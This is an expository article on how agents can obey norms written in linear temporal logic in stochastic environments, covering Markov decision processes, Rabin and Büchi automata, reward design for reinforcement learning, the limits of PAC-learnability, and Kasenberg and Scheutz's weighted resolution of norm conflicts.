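# Learning and Obeying Norms Written in Temporal Logic in Stochastic Environments

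## Norms as formulas about an uncertain world

A norm is a rule that people expect an agent to follow, such as keeping the floor clean, not interrupting someone's telephone call, or letting nobody come to harm. One way to give a robot or a program such a rule is to write it as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens at successive moments. The agent then chooses actions to make the formula true. It only partly controls what happens, since motors slip and people walk where they like, so its plans must account for probabilities. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University combined norms in temporal logic with planning under uncertainty in a series of papers from 2017 onward, some with Thomas Arnold.

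### Norms, goals and preferences

A goal names a state of affairs to bring about, and an agent can drop it once that state is reached, whereas a norm constrains how the agent behaves whatever goal it is pursuing. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, illustrate the practical consequences with a rescue robot that searches a building room by room. When several robots share the building, each should report a room as surveyed before it moves to another, or two of them may search the same room. A programmer could give the robot the additional goal that the others know the room is done, but few agent programming languages can state a goal with an ordering in time, so the robot may not send the message until three rooms later. Adding a rule ("if you have surveyed a room, tell the others") doesn't ensure the right order either, because the robot already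 has a rule that sends it out of finished rooms, and nothing makes the new rule fire first.

Preferences also differ from norms in that they rank outcomes, and a good outcome in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. A norm taken by itself only divides the possible courses of events into those that comply and those that do not. This contrast weakens once norms carry weights, which Kasenberg and Scheutz use to settle conflicts. A norm-following agent can still have goals and preferences. In the design described in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018), the norms mainly determine which actions remain available in each situation, and a separate algorithm for reaching goals or collecting reward can choose among them.

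### A robot, a human and a Markov decision process

The same paper introduces a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a human. The robot has a battery of 10 units (5 in one of the four test scenarios) and 10 units of health. Each step of vacuuming removes 1 unit of dirt and drains 2 units of battery. Waiting away from the dock drains 1 unit of battery, and waiting in the dock restores 3. Nothing restores health. The human changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step and, in three of the scenarios, leaves a new mess in the current room with probability 0.2. An ordinary mess takes two steps to clean. A puddle of water damages the robot that vacuums it, and broken glass also injures the human who walks in on it. The robot can also move, dock and, in some circumstances, warn the human about a mess, after which the human can enter the room safely. A robot with no battery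 or no health left can take only one action, which Kasenberg and Scheutz call *beDead*.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a situation like this. It lists the states that the world can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend on the current state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, define an MDP as a tuple ⟨S, U, A, P, s₀, Π, L⟩, where

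- S is a finite set of states (for the robot, a state would record its position, battery, health and docking status, the human's room, and every mess);
- U is a finite set of actions, and A(s) is the subset available in state s;
- P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- s₀ is the initial state;
- Π is a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as *roomsClean*;
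- L is the labelling function, so that L(s) is the set of propositions true in state s.

Suppose the robot waits for one step while both rooms are clean. If the human's moves and messes are independent of each other, P gives four outcomes nonzero probability. The human stays and makes no mess with probability 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70, stays and makes a mess with probability 0.175, moves and makes no mess with probability 0.10, and moves and makes a mess with probability 0.025. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent has exact values for all such probabilities, but concede that in practice it rarely does.

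The labelling function connects this model to the norms, because a norm refers to propositions and never to particular states. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018), also by Kasenberg and Scheutz, lists this among the advantages of logic, because an agent can carry a norm into any new environment with the same basic propositions.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, where P gives every transition a probability above zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. In general, it assigns a probability to each available action based on the whole trajectory so far. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, and a *deterministic* one always assigns all the probability to a single action. Obeying a norm often requires a policy that uses the trajectory. For example, whether the rescue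 robot may leave a room depends on whether it has already sent its message, and the room may look the same either way.

Most work on MDPs adds a reward function R(s, a, s′), a number that the agent receives for each transition. One could pay the vacuum robot 1 for every step that ends with both rooms clean. The agent then tries to make the expected value of the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

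as large as possible, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Discounting keeps the total finite and makes the distant future count for less. With γ = 0.99, the value Kasenberg and Scheutz use for the robot, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, and a single reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy from experience. It tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and shifts towards behaviour that raises the discounted sum of rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the trajectories of a demonstrator that already behaves well and looks for a reward function R that explains them. A reward of zero everywhere would "explain" any behaviour, so IRL algorithms typically look for the rewards that best separate the demonstrator from an agent acting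 at random. IRL is the main alternative to learning norms as formulas. Kasenberg and Scheutz omit rewards from their MDPs and use formulas instead.

### What the formulas mean

LTL takes the atomic propositions and the usual connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if–then) and adds four operators that refer to time. A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where each σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. An infinite trajectory supplies such a sequence through the labelling function: σᵢ = L(sᵢ). For any formulas φ and ψ,

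- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1;
- G φ ("always") holds at step i if φ holds at step i and at every later step;
- F φ ("eventually") holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some later step;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

The sequence satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Operators can nest, so G F *docked* requires the robot to keep returning to its dock forever, whereas F G *docked* requires it to dock at some point and stay there forever.

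Kasenberg and Scheutz give the vacuum robot four norms, each of a different kind.

| | Norm | Kind | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Keep all rooms clean | duty | G *roomsClean* |
| N2 | Do not be damaged | safety norm | G ¬*robotDamaged* |
| N3 | Do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | moral norm | for every x: G (*human*(x) → ¬*injured*(x)) |
| N4 | Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | social norm | for every h: G (*human*(h) → (¬*talk*(r) U ¬*talking*(h))) |

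In N4, r is the robot. LTL cannot quantify over people, so "for every h" abbreviates one copy of the formula per person, and this world contains one person. The paper prints N3 without the outer brackets. Read strictly, that version would forbid injury only at the first step, which is clearly not the intention. None of the formulas contains a word for "ought". N1 states that the rooms are always clean, and the obligation comes from the agent's task of making that statement true.

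N4 is the least obvious of the four norms. With one human present throughout, it reduces to G (¬*talk* U ¬*talking*). In an example trace, the human is on the telephone at steps 0 and 1 and then hangs up, the robot speaks at step 2, and both are silent from then on.

| Step | Human talking | Robot talking | Does ¬*talk* U ¬*talking* hold at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | Yes: the human is off the telephone at step 2, and the robot is silent at steps 0 and 1 |
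| 1 | yes | no | Yes: the robot is silent at step 1, and the call is over at step 2 |
| 2 | no | yes | Yes: the human is already silent, so the robot may speak |
| 3 onward | no | no | Yes, for the same reason |

The "until" part holds at every step, so G holds at step 0 and the robot has complied. If the robot spoke at step 1 instead, the formula would fail because the human is still talking then and the robot is not silent.

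The check also shows that the formula adds a requirement missing from the English sentence. φ U ψ requires ψ to come true at some point, so if the human never hung up, N4 would be false even if the robot stayed silent forever. This hardly matters in the scenario that uses N4, because the human stays on the line at each step with probability 0.8, so the call eventually ends. But a designer who writes norms in LTL can easily add a requirement that the original rule did not contain, and can place it on the wrong party, as here on the human rather than the robot.

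In a stochastic environment, a policy rarely guarantees that a formula is true or that it is false. Instead, each policy M has a probability Pr(φ) of satisfying φ, which is the probability that an infinite trajectory under M makes φ true. Suppose there is broken glass in Room 1, the human starts in Room 2, and the robot neither cleans up nor gives a warning. The human stays out of Room 1 for ten steps with probability 0.875¹⁰, about 26 percent, and this probability approaches zero as the number of steps grows. A policy of ignoring the glass forever therefore satisfies N3 with probability zero, even if the risk at each step is small.

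### From program verification to social norms

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for proving programs correct. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, dealt with software such as operating systems, which are meant to run indefinitely. Such programs can't be judged by their final output, so Pnueli asked about *invariance* (does a property hold throughout the run?) and *eventuality* (if a request arrives, does the system at some point grant it?). He needed only G and F for this, and he counted the present as part of the future, as the definitions above do. "Next" and "until" came with the more expressive logics that followed, according to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991). Pnueli remarked in passing that his general framework also covered programs that drive robots, though all his examples were about software.

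In 2007, Ågotnes and colleagues expressed norms in Normative Temporal Logic, which Kasenberg and Scheutz describe as a generalization of computation tree logic, a different temporal logic from LTL. In 2013, van Riemsdijk and colleagues wrote the rescue robot's rule as an LTL formula and built a layer on top of the agent's ordinary decision-making that blocks forbidden actions and inserts required ones. Their model is deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one result. They also set aside which norm to break when no compliant action exists. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015), van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues studied compliance over infinite runs and proved that an agent of their kind can guarantee it if and only if its norms never conflict. The result does not address what an agent should do when its norms do conflict.

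Roboticists had meanwhile applied LTL to uncertain environments, though not to norms. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) considered a robot that picks up and delivers items in a building, where its movements may go wrong and an item may be missing when it arrives. They modelled this as an MDP and used methods from program verification to show how to compute the policy most likely to satisfy any given LTL formula. One of their sample specifications requires the robot to complete a task while always avoiding two kinds of place, which has the same form as N2 with a task added.

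Kasenberg and Scheutz adopted this planning method and used the formulas to represent moral and social norms. They wrote in 2018 that they knew of no other work that used LTL directly for that purpose in MDPs. Their 2017 paper had already addressed the inverse problem of inferring a formula from observed behaviour.

### Obeying, resolving conflicts, learning

Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, sets out a research programme based on this combination. The basic problem is obedience, which means finding a policy for a given MDP that satisfies a given norm with the highest possible probability. This is hard because the best action may depend on past events that the MDP's states do not record. The solution is to run the MDP alongside an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far the norm has progressed.

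Some norms are impossible for the agent to satisfy, and N1 is one of them even on its own. The human keeps making messes, and a full battery allows at most five steps of vacuuming before the robot has to recharge, so the rooms cannot always be clean. Every policy satisfies N1 with probability zero, and by that measure a robot that vacuums as much as it can is no better than one that never leaves its dock. Kasenberg calls any such situation a norm conflict, and the agent needs a principled way to choose the least bad behavior in it.

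An agent also needs a way to acquire norms. Kasenberg argues that people may have too many norms for anyone to program in advance, and that norms vary between cultures and over time, so an agent should be able to learn them from instruction or from watching others. Conflicts between norms make this harder too, because a person the agent watches may be compromising between them. That person's behaviour then fits none of the norms exactly, and the agent has to work out both what the norms are and how much each matters to that person.

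## Obeying one norm with the highest possible probability

An agent that knows its transition probabilities can compute exactly which policy is most likely to obey a norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the method of Ding and colleagues. They turn the norm's formula into an automaton, combine it with the MDP, find the parts of the combined model in which the agent can comply forever, and maximise the probability of reaching them.

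A robot in a care home must carry medicine from its dock to the ward, return to the dock, and never enter a certain bedroom. As a formula, the norm is

G ¬*bedroom* ∧ F (*ward* ∧ F *dock*).

Two routes connect the dock and the ward. The short one takes a single step past the bedroom door, and with probability 0.2 the robot ends up in the bedroom. The long one takes two steps through a gallery, and on each step the robot ends up in the bedroom with probability 0.02. From the gallery, the robot can go to either the dock or the ward. It can wait only in the dock. The MDP has four states, one for each place, and each place has a proposition of the same name.

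### From the formula to an automaton

Standard algorithms translate any LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the agent's successive states. It consists of

- a finite set Q of automaton states, with an initial state q₀;
- an alphabet Σ, here the possible sets of true propositions;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next automaton state for the current one and the label just read;
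- a list of pairs (Fin₁, Inf₁), …, (Finₘ, Infₘ), where each Fin and each Inf is a set of automaton states.

A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in Fin only finitely often and visits states in Inf infinitely often. The accepting runs are exactly those that satisfy the formula. The care-home norm needs four automaton states.

| State | What has happened so far | Next state after *ward* | after *dock* | after *gallery* | after *bedroom* |
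|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | no visit to the ward yet | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | ward visited, not yet back in the dock | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ | q₃ |
| q₂ | errand complete | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | bedroom entered | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

A single pair is enough, with Fin = {q₃} and Inf = {q₂}. The Fin set is redundant here, because a run that enters q₃ never returns to q₂. The Fin set matters for a formula such as F G *docked*, under which the robot may leave its dock any finite number of times. An automaton for that formula needs one state for "docked" and one for "out", with "out" in Fin and "docked" in Inf.

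### The product MDP, and why memory matters

The agent runs the automaton alongside the MDP. A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), and the available actions are those of s. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's definition, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ when it reads the label of s′, and with probability zero otherwise. P× denotes these transition probabilities.

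All the randomness therefore comes from the original MDP, and the automaton's transitions are deterministic. The robot starts in (dock, q₀), moves to (ward, q₁) when it reaches the ward, and moves to (dock, q₂) when it returns to the dock.

In the original MDP, the gallery is one state, but the robot should go one way with the medicine and the other way without it. The dock is also one state, but the robot should leave it at first and stay there at the end. A stationary policy cannot make these distinctions. If the robot never leaves the dock, the medicine never arrives. If it leaves the dock with any positive probability, it will leave again after every return, and because each trip carries some risk of entering the bedroom, it will eventually do so with probability one. Every stationary policy in the original MDP, randomised or not, therefore satisfies this norm with probability zero.

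In the product, (gallery, q₀) and (gallery, q₁) are different states, so a stationary policy can assign them different actions. To use such a policy in the real building, the robot needs to remember only the automaton state q. It updates q after every step and looks up the action for its current place and q.

### Accepting end components and the linear program

An end component is a set of product states together with a set of permitted actions for each state. An agent that uses only those actions can get from any state in the set to any other and never leaves the set. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. If an agent inside an accepting end component gives every permitted action a nonzero probability, then with probability one it will visit all of the component's states infinitely often and so satisfy the formula.

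In the care home, (dock, q₂) with the action *wait* is an accepting end component. It cannot include the gallery, because any trip there risks entering the bedroom. (dock, q₀) with *wait* is also an end component, but it is not accepting, because the robot stays in its dock forever and never completes the errand.

Under any policy the agent eventually settles into some end component with probability one. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, which a linear program can find. It has one variable x(s, q) for each product state. In the usual form, the program minimises the sum of the variables subject to

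- x(s, q) = 1 for every state in an accepting end component, and x(s, q) ≥ 0 elsewhere;
- x(s, q) ≥ Σ P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) x(s′, q′) for every other state and every available action a, where the sum runs over all (s′, q′).

The second line requires each state's value to be at least that of its best action, and the minimisation removes any excess. For the care home, working backwards from the completed errand gives the values.

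| Product state | Value of each action | x |
|---|---|---|
| (dock, q₂) | in the accepting end component | 1 |
| (gallery, q₁) | to the dock 0.98; to the ward 0.941 | 0.98 |
| (ward, q₁) | short route 0.8; gallery 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960 | 0.960 |
| (gallery, q₀) | to the ward 0.98 × 0.960 = 0.941; back to the dock 0.904 | 0.941 |
| (dock, q₀) | short route 0.8 × 0.960 = 0.768; gallery 0.98 × 0.941 = 0.922; wait 0.922 | 0.922 |

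The best policy takes the long route both ways and complies with probability 0.922. The short route both ways would give 0.64.

In the last row, waiting has the same value as leaving by the gallery, because the robot can always leave at the next step. But a robot that waits at every step never delivers anything. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner therefore returns all the best actions for each product state, and the robot must choose each of them with nonzero probability. The robot then leaves eventually, but the formula doesn't reward it for leaving soon. When the highest possible probability of obeying the norm is zero, as in a norm conflict, the method gives no guidance.

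### Rewards built from the automaton

The linear program requires the transition probabilities P, which a robot new to the building does not have. The robot could estimate them first and then plan, but it would have to store a model of the whole environment. Alternatively, it can compute rewards from the automaton and use them to train an ordinary reinforcement learner. This is possible because the automaton is known even when P is not. After each move, the robot observes its new state and looks up the next automaton state q, which gives it experience of the product MDP.

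Sadigh, Kim and colleagues proposed the first scheme of this kind in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They give the agent a positive reward in product states in Inf, a negative reward in those in Fin, and zero elsewhere. Each pair in the automaton gets its own reward function, and the learner runs once for each. Their theorem covers norms that some policy satisfies with probability 1. They argue that, for at least one pair, the learner will find such a policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough.

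The theorem does not cover the care-home norm, because even the best policy violates it with probability 0.078. With a discount factor near 1, once the penalty is more than about twelve times the reward, the robot maximizes its expected return by never leaving its dock, which satisfies the norm with probability zero.

Dropping the penalty and giving the robot 1 for each step it spends in q₂ creates a different problem. The robot collects more the sooner it finishes, so on each leg it compares 0.8γ for the short route with 0.960γ² for the long one. It prefers the short route whenever γ is below about 0.83. A discount factor of 0.95 would make it choose the long route. But if the short route were safe with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, the long route would still be better, and the robot would choose it only for γ above 0.989. A designer who does not know the probabilities therefore cannot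 know which discount factor is high enough.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues fails even for norms that some policy satisfies with certainty. Their counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The agent must settle forever in either of the two cells next to its start, and must never enter the cell diagonally opposite. The action *go* leads from the start to one neighbour with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p, and *rest* keeps the agent where it is. The agent is certain to satisfy the norm if it goes once and then rests forever. But the automaton has two pairs, and each gives a reward for only one of the two good cells. An agent that lands in the other good cell therefore moves on, at the risk of entering the forbidden one. With p = 1/2, the learned policy satisfies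 the norm with probability 2/3, whichever pair the designer picks.

A second flaw remains even when there is only one pair and nothing to penalise. The average reward depends on how often the rewarded events happen, but a formula only requires that they keep happening. Suppose one policy is certain to earn a reward of 1 at every tenth step, for an average of 0.1 per step. Another has a one-half chance of earning that reward at every step and otherwise never earns it, so its expected average is 0.5. The learner prefers the second policy, which lowers its probability of complying from one to one half.

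Hahn and colleagues fixed both flaws. First, they replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton has one set of accepting transitions and accepts a run that takes transitions from this set infinitely often. The limit-deterministic kind has an initial part with no accepting transitions and a deterministic final part. Moving from the initial part to the final part requires a guess about what will happen from then on, which the learner makes as an extra action. On the grid, the learner can move and see which cell it has reached before it commits to staying there.

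The second change concerns the reward. Hahn and colleagues add a final state to the product, and each time the agent takes an accepting transition, it moves to that state with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number slightly below 1. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches the final state. An agent that keeps taking accepting transitions forever is certain to reach it, however rarely it takes them, but an agent that stops after k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is close to zero if ζ is close enough to 1. They proved that, above some threshold for ζ, the policy most likely to reach the final state is also the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, this holds for any ζ between 0 and 1.

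They tested the method on 21 models, the largest with 122 states before the product, and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker that had full access to each MDP. One model shows the effect of ζ. In it, the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has many accepting transitions but leads to a region with none, and the second has none until its end, where they recur forever. The learner was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, it did not distinguish the two chains when ζ was low. Its estimate for the first chain fell to the true value of zero only at ζ = 0.9999. At that setting, an agent takes an average of 10,000 accepting transitions before it receives any reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular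 Objectives*, acknowledged that the rewards come very late and reshaped them in a way that amounts to a special form of discounting.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also objected that Q-learning without proper discounting can get stuck. If all its estimates start at 1, for example, experience never lowers them. They drop the final state and use two discount factors. The agent earns a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state. It discounts by γ_B after such a state and by γ after any other, with γ much closer to 1 than γ_B. An endless series of accepting states then adds up to almost exactly 1, because (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A series that stops after k visits adds up to at most 1 − γ_B^k, which approaches 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The value of a policy therefore approaches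 its probability of satisfying the formula. In the care home with γ = 0.99, the long route both ways is worth 0.886 and the short route 0.627, so the learner ranks them correctly.

At about the same time, Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed a simpler version, with a fixed reward in accepting states and ordinary discounting. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) compares the three designs. The simpler version does not always lead to an optimal policy. The other two do, but only when ζ or γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, users set a high value without knowing whether it exceeds the threshold.

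### Why no finite sample is enough

The dependence on unknown probabilities is unavoidable. A formula is "probably approximately correct" learnable (PAC-learnable) if, for every error ε and failure rate δ, a learner can use some number N of sampled transitions to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best possible. N may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the MDP, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether it is true. None of the vacuum robot's four norms is finitary, because each begins with "always".

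A two-state version of their argument shows the reason. An agent starts in a state called *safe* and must obey G *safe*. It has two actions. One of them keeps it safe with certainty. The other leads, with a small probability p, to a second state from which there is no return. The agent does not know which action is which. Always choosing the first satisfies the norm with probability one, and always choosing the second satisfies it with probability zero, however small p is, as with the vacuum robot that ignores the broken glass. Until the agent has seen an accident, the two actions look identical. The chance of seeing none in N trials is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the agent can only guess. To fail with probability at most δ, it needs

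N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 230 trials if p is 0.01, about 23,000 if p is 0.0001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. For any N the designer chooses, some environment has a p so small that N trials are not enough. Yang and colleagues proved their result even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will, which no real robot can do.

In experiments, they ran several published algorithms, including those of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al., on small MDPs of this type. With Bozkurt's algorithm and the formula F *h* (eventually reach state *h*), they varied p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. The other algorithms behaved the same way.

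Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety formulas, which require that something bad never happens. They trace the result to a lack of robustness, which affects planners as well as learners. In the two-state example, suppose the planner's estimates are wrong by one in a million, so that the perfect action appears slightly risky and the risky one perfect. The planner then picks the risky action and predicts compliance with probability one, while the true probability is zero. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a small enough error in the model always reduces the expected reward only slightly. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume exact probabilities, and their method can depend heavily on that assumption for norms of the form "always".

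Several workarounds exist, each with a drawback. A designer can put a time limit on the norm, for example by requiring clean rooms for the next 100 steps. That formula is finitary and hence learnable, but it gives the robot no incentive to keep the rooms clean afterwards. Using logics of finite traces, as restraining bolts do, is a related approach.

A second way is to discount the distant future so that it hardly counts. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the relaxed objectives of Hahn, Bozkurt and others are PAC-learnable for any fixed ζ or γ. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general PAC-learnability result for objectives whose value a program can approximate as closely as desired from a long enough initial part of the trajectory. But the relaxed objective matches the original formula only in a limit that no actual setting of ζ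 or γ reaches, and the two can differ greatly, as they do for the care-home robot when γ is below 0.83.

Knowledge about the environment also helps. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the agent in the two-state example can try an action 300 times. A risky action has less than a 5 percent chance of causing no accident in all 300 trials. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) proved a guarantee that assumes such a lower bound. The assumption is plausible for a wheel that slips, but much less so for the rare accidents that safety norms are mostly about. A learner can also report how far from optimal its policy might be, as an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) does, although sometimes it can only report that the policy could be as bad as possible.

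Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm converges to the best policy for every LTL formula, given unlimited time but no prior knowledge of the probabilities. They also observed that existing algorithms work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggested that realistic environments may have structure that the worst-case examples lack. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata of 2018 and 2019 remain in use. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts them on the grounds that Rabin automata and unrestricted Büchi automata both cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

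## Conflicting norms: suspending some of them at a cost

An agent with several norms φ₁, …, φₙ can join them into one formula, φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, and look for the policy most likely to satisfy it. When the norms conflict, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, so the planner returns every action in every state as equally good. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend a norm temporarily, with a penalty for each step of suspension, and look for the policy with the lowest expected penalty.

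### Conflict and normative explosion

Philosophers know the underlying difficulty from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Write O φ for "φ is obligatory" and ◇ φ for "φ is possible". Kasenberg and Scheutz take their definition of a conflict from the logician Lou Goble:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ).

Someone who promises one friend to meet Jones, and another friend not to, has created such a conflict. Standard deontic logic rules it out by an axiom under which nothing is obligatory if its negation is. Deleting the axiom is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, because the remaining principles then produce *normative explosion*:

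1. O j and O ¬j, by the two promises.
2. O (j ∧ ¬j), because two obligations add up to an obligation to do both (aggregation).
3. j ∧ ¬j implies any statement q whatever, as every contradiction does in classical logic.
4. O q, because anything that follows from an obligatory statement is obligatory too (inheritance).

It follows that the person who made the two promises must do everything, including burn down Jones's house. Blocking the argument at step 2, 3 or 4 avoids this conclusion but also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose the same person must visit Tom and, if visiting Tom, must hand him a letter. Neither duty involves Jones, yet none of the three weakened logics allows the conclusion that the person must give Tom the letter. More recent "adaptive" logics give up a principle only for the obligations that conflict. Goble, in *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), found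 several existing proposals unsatisfactory and added a new one.

Many conflicts arise from circumstances rather than from a contradiction between the norms. A robot that must warn someone about broken glass and must not interrupt a telephone call faces a conflict only if the person is on the telephone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most conflict-tolerant logics neglect this case. Such conflicts also lead to a contradiction, because aggregation makes it obligatory to do both things, and "ought implies can" then implies that doing both is possible, when by assumption it is not.

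Kasenberg and Scheutz do not choose among these logics. Their formulas contain no obligation operator O, and their agent never derives one obligation from another, so a conflict cannot make everything obligatory. They still need a rule for deciding which norms to obey, and they start from two principles. The agent may break an obligation that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Obligations of equal rank have numerical weights, and the agent obeys the compatible subset with the largest total weight. Their algorithm uses only the weights and represents each norm as a pair ⟨w, φ⟩ of a positive number and an LTL formula, although they note that a strict ranking would be another option.

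Probability also changes what counts as a conflict. N1 does not conflict with anything in the deontic sense, because it is possible that the human in the vacuum robot's world never makes a mess. But the probability of this is zero, so the robot still needs guidance.

### Keep or suspend

*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* has the simplest definition of the cost. Take a trajectory τ that breaks a norm φ and delete a set J of time steps from it, so that the steps on either side of each gap become neighbours. If the remaining trajectory satisfies φ, then J is one way to excuse the violation. The *violation cost* is the discounted size of the cheapest such set:

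Viol_φ(τ) = the minimum of Σ γᵗ over t in J, for all sets J such that τ without J satisfies φ.

With several norms, the total cost is w₁ Viol_φ₁(τ) + … + wₙ Viol_φₙ(τ). Each norm has its own J, so a step the agent skips for one norm still counts for the others.

In the telephone example, the human talks at steps 0 and 1 and then hangs up. If the robot speaks at step 1, deleting that step leaves a trace in which it never interrupts. With a weight of 5 and γ = 0.99, the interruption costs 5 × 0.99 = 4.95. For a norm of the form "always p", the agent must delete exactly the steps at which p is false, so the cost is the norm's weight times the discounted number of those steps. If the norm fails at every step forever, the cost is its weight times 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 times its weight when γ = 0.99.

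There are infinitely many sets J to compare, so Kasenberg and Scheutz turn the choice into a series of small decisions. Their *conflict resolution automaton* has the same states, starting state and acceptance condition as the norm's Rabin automaton. At every step, however, it reads a "norm action" along with the label σ:

- after *keep*, it moves from q to δ(q, σ) as usual, and the agent pays nothing;
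- after *susp* (suspend), it stays in q, and the agent pays w.

The violation cost is the sum of these penalties, each discounted by γᵗ. The automaton for N1 needs one state for "clean so far" and another for "has been dirty", which it can never leave once entered. Without suspension, the first dirty step would make compliance permanently impossible. With suspension, the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for that step, but the automaton stays in the first state, so the robot still has a reason to clean. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) instead uses a terminal state with one large penalty for breaking the formula. This deters the first violation but penalizes a short lapse as much as a permanent one.

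The idea of skipping a step for a penalty came from robotics. Kasenberg and Scheutz credit papers by Reyes Castro, Tumova, Lahijanian and their colleagues (2013–2015), which applied "weighted skipping" to finite paths in deterministic environments. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended it to infinite trajectories and uncertain outcomes.

### Planning for all the norms together

To track every norm, each state of the product MDP now combines a state s of the original MDP with one automaton state qᵢ per norm. Each action combines a physical action with a choice of *keep* or *susp* for every norm. A dummy state before the initial state lets the agent suspend norms for the initial state too.

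*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* expresses the lowest expected cost of taking action a in a product state as

V(s, q₁, …, qₙ; a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · min over ã of [ w₁ã₁ + … + wₙãₙ + γ · min over a′ of V(s′, q′₁, …, q′ₙ; a′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The number ãᵢ is 1 if the agent suspends norm i and 0 if it keeps it. In the first case q′ᵢ = qᵢ, and in the second q′ᵢ = δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s′)). This resembles the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs, in which the value of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The unusual part is the minimum over ã inside the sum. It means that the agent sees which state it has reached before it decides which norms to suspend.

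In the AAAI paper's definition, the agent instead chooses its norm actions together with its physical action, before it knows the outcome. Read literally, this means that an agent taking a small risk of injuring someone would have to suspend N3 in advance and incur its full weight, even if no injury followed. The costs that Kasenberg and Scheutz report for their scenarios fit the later equation, in which the agent incurs the weight only when the injury occurs.

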